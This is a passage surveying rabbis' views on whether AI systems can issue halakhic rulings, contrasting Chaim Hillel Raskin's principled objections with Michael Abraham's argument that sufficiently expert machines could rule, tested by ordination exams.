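Among rabbis, Chaim Hillel Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, rejects machine rulings in principle. He mentions that AI makes many errors, but most of his reasons have nothing to do with accuracy:

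- A rabbi has to know the questioner, since the right ruling can depend on that person's circumstances and level of observance.
- Students learn much of the skill by working with a teacher, and each community has its own tradition.
- The Torah tells Jews to bring their questions to the judges of their own time, which Raskin takes to mean living people.
- A God-fearing rabbi receives heavenly help in ruling correctly.

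To illustrate the last reason, Raskin tells a story about the Noda Biyehuda, a famous eighteenth-century posek. In the story, people tested him when he was a young rabbi, and he answered every question correctly except one about an invented case, because he had no heavenly help with a question nobody needed answered.

Perfect citations would not meet any of these four objections. A service could partly address the first by asking users about their circumstances, but the last two exclude machines however well they perform.

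A columnist for Israel National News accepts many such objections but argues that, because people already put their questions to chatbots, rabbis and the owners of text collections such as Sefaria should help make the answers more accurate. The column compares this with earlier efforts to persuade rabbis to publish their rulings online. It also reports that Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University thinks Jews should not turn to AI for rulings even if it learns to apply halakha properly.

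The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, disagrees with the objections in principle. He argues that today's poskim, unlike the ancient high court, have no formal authority. People rely on them because they are experts, so a machine with enough expertise could also issue rulings. He was replying to Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who had cited Menashe Klein's opinion that a Torah scroll is better checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that made none. Abraham calls Klein's objection, which would apply however accurate the computer was, absurd.

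Abraham also responds to the argument that a rabbi must know the questioner. According to an AI-written summary on his site, he thinks a posek should explain the options and the drawbacks of each, then let the questioner decide. His site now advertises an AI assistant based on his writings and lectures.

Abraham suggests testing whether a machine is good enough to rule by giving it the exams for rabbinic ordination and having poskim evaluate its rulings. Perfect citations would not be enough to pass, because he also expects a ruling to rest on sound arguments and analogies. Writing a few months after ChatGPT's release, he thought these would be much harder for machines than looking up precedents, but he expected machines to manage them in time.
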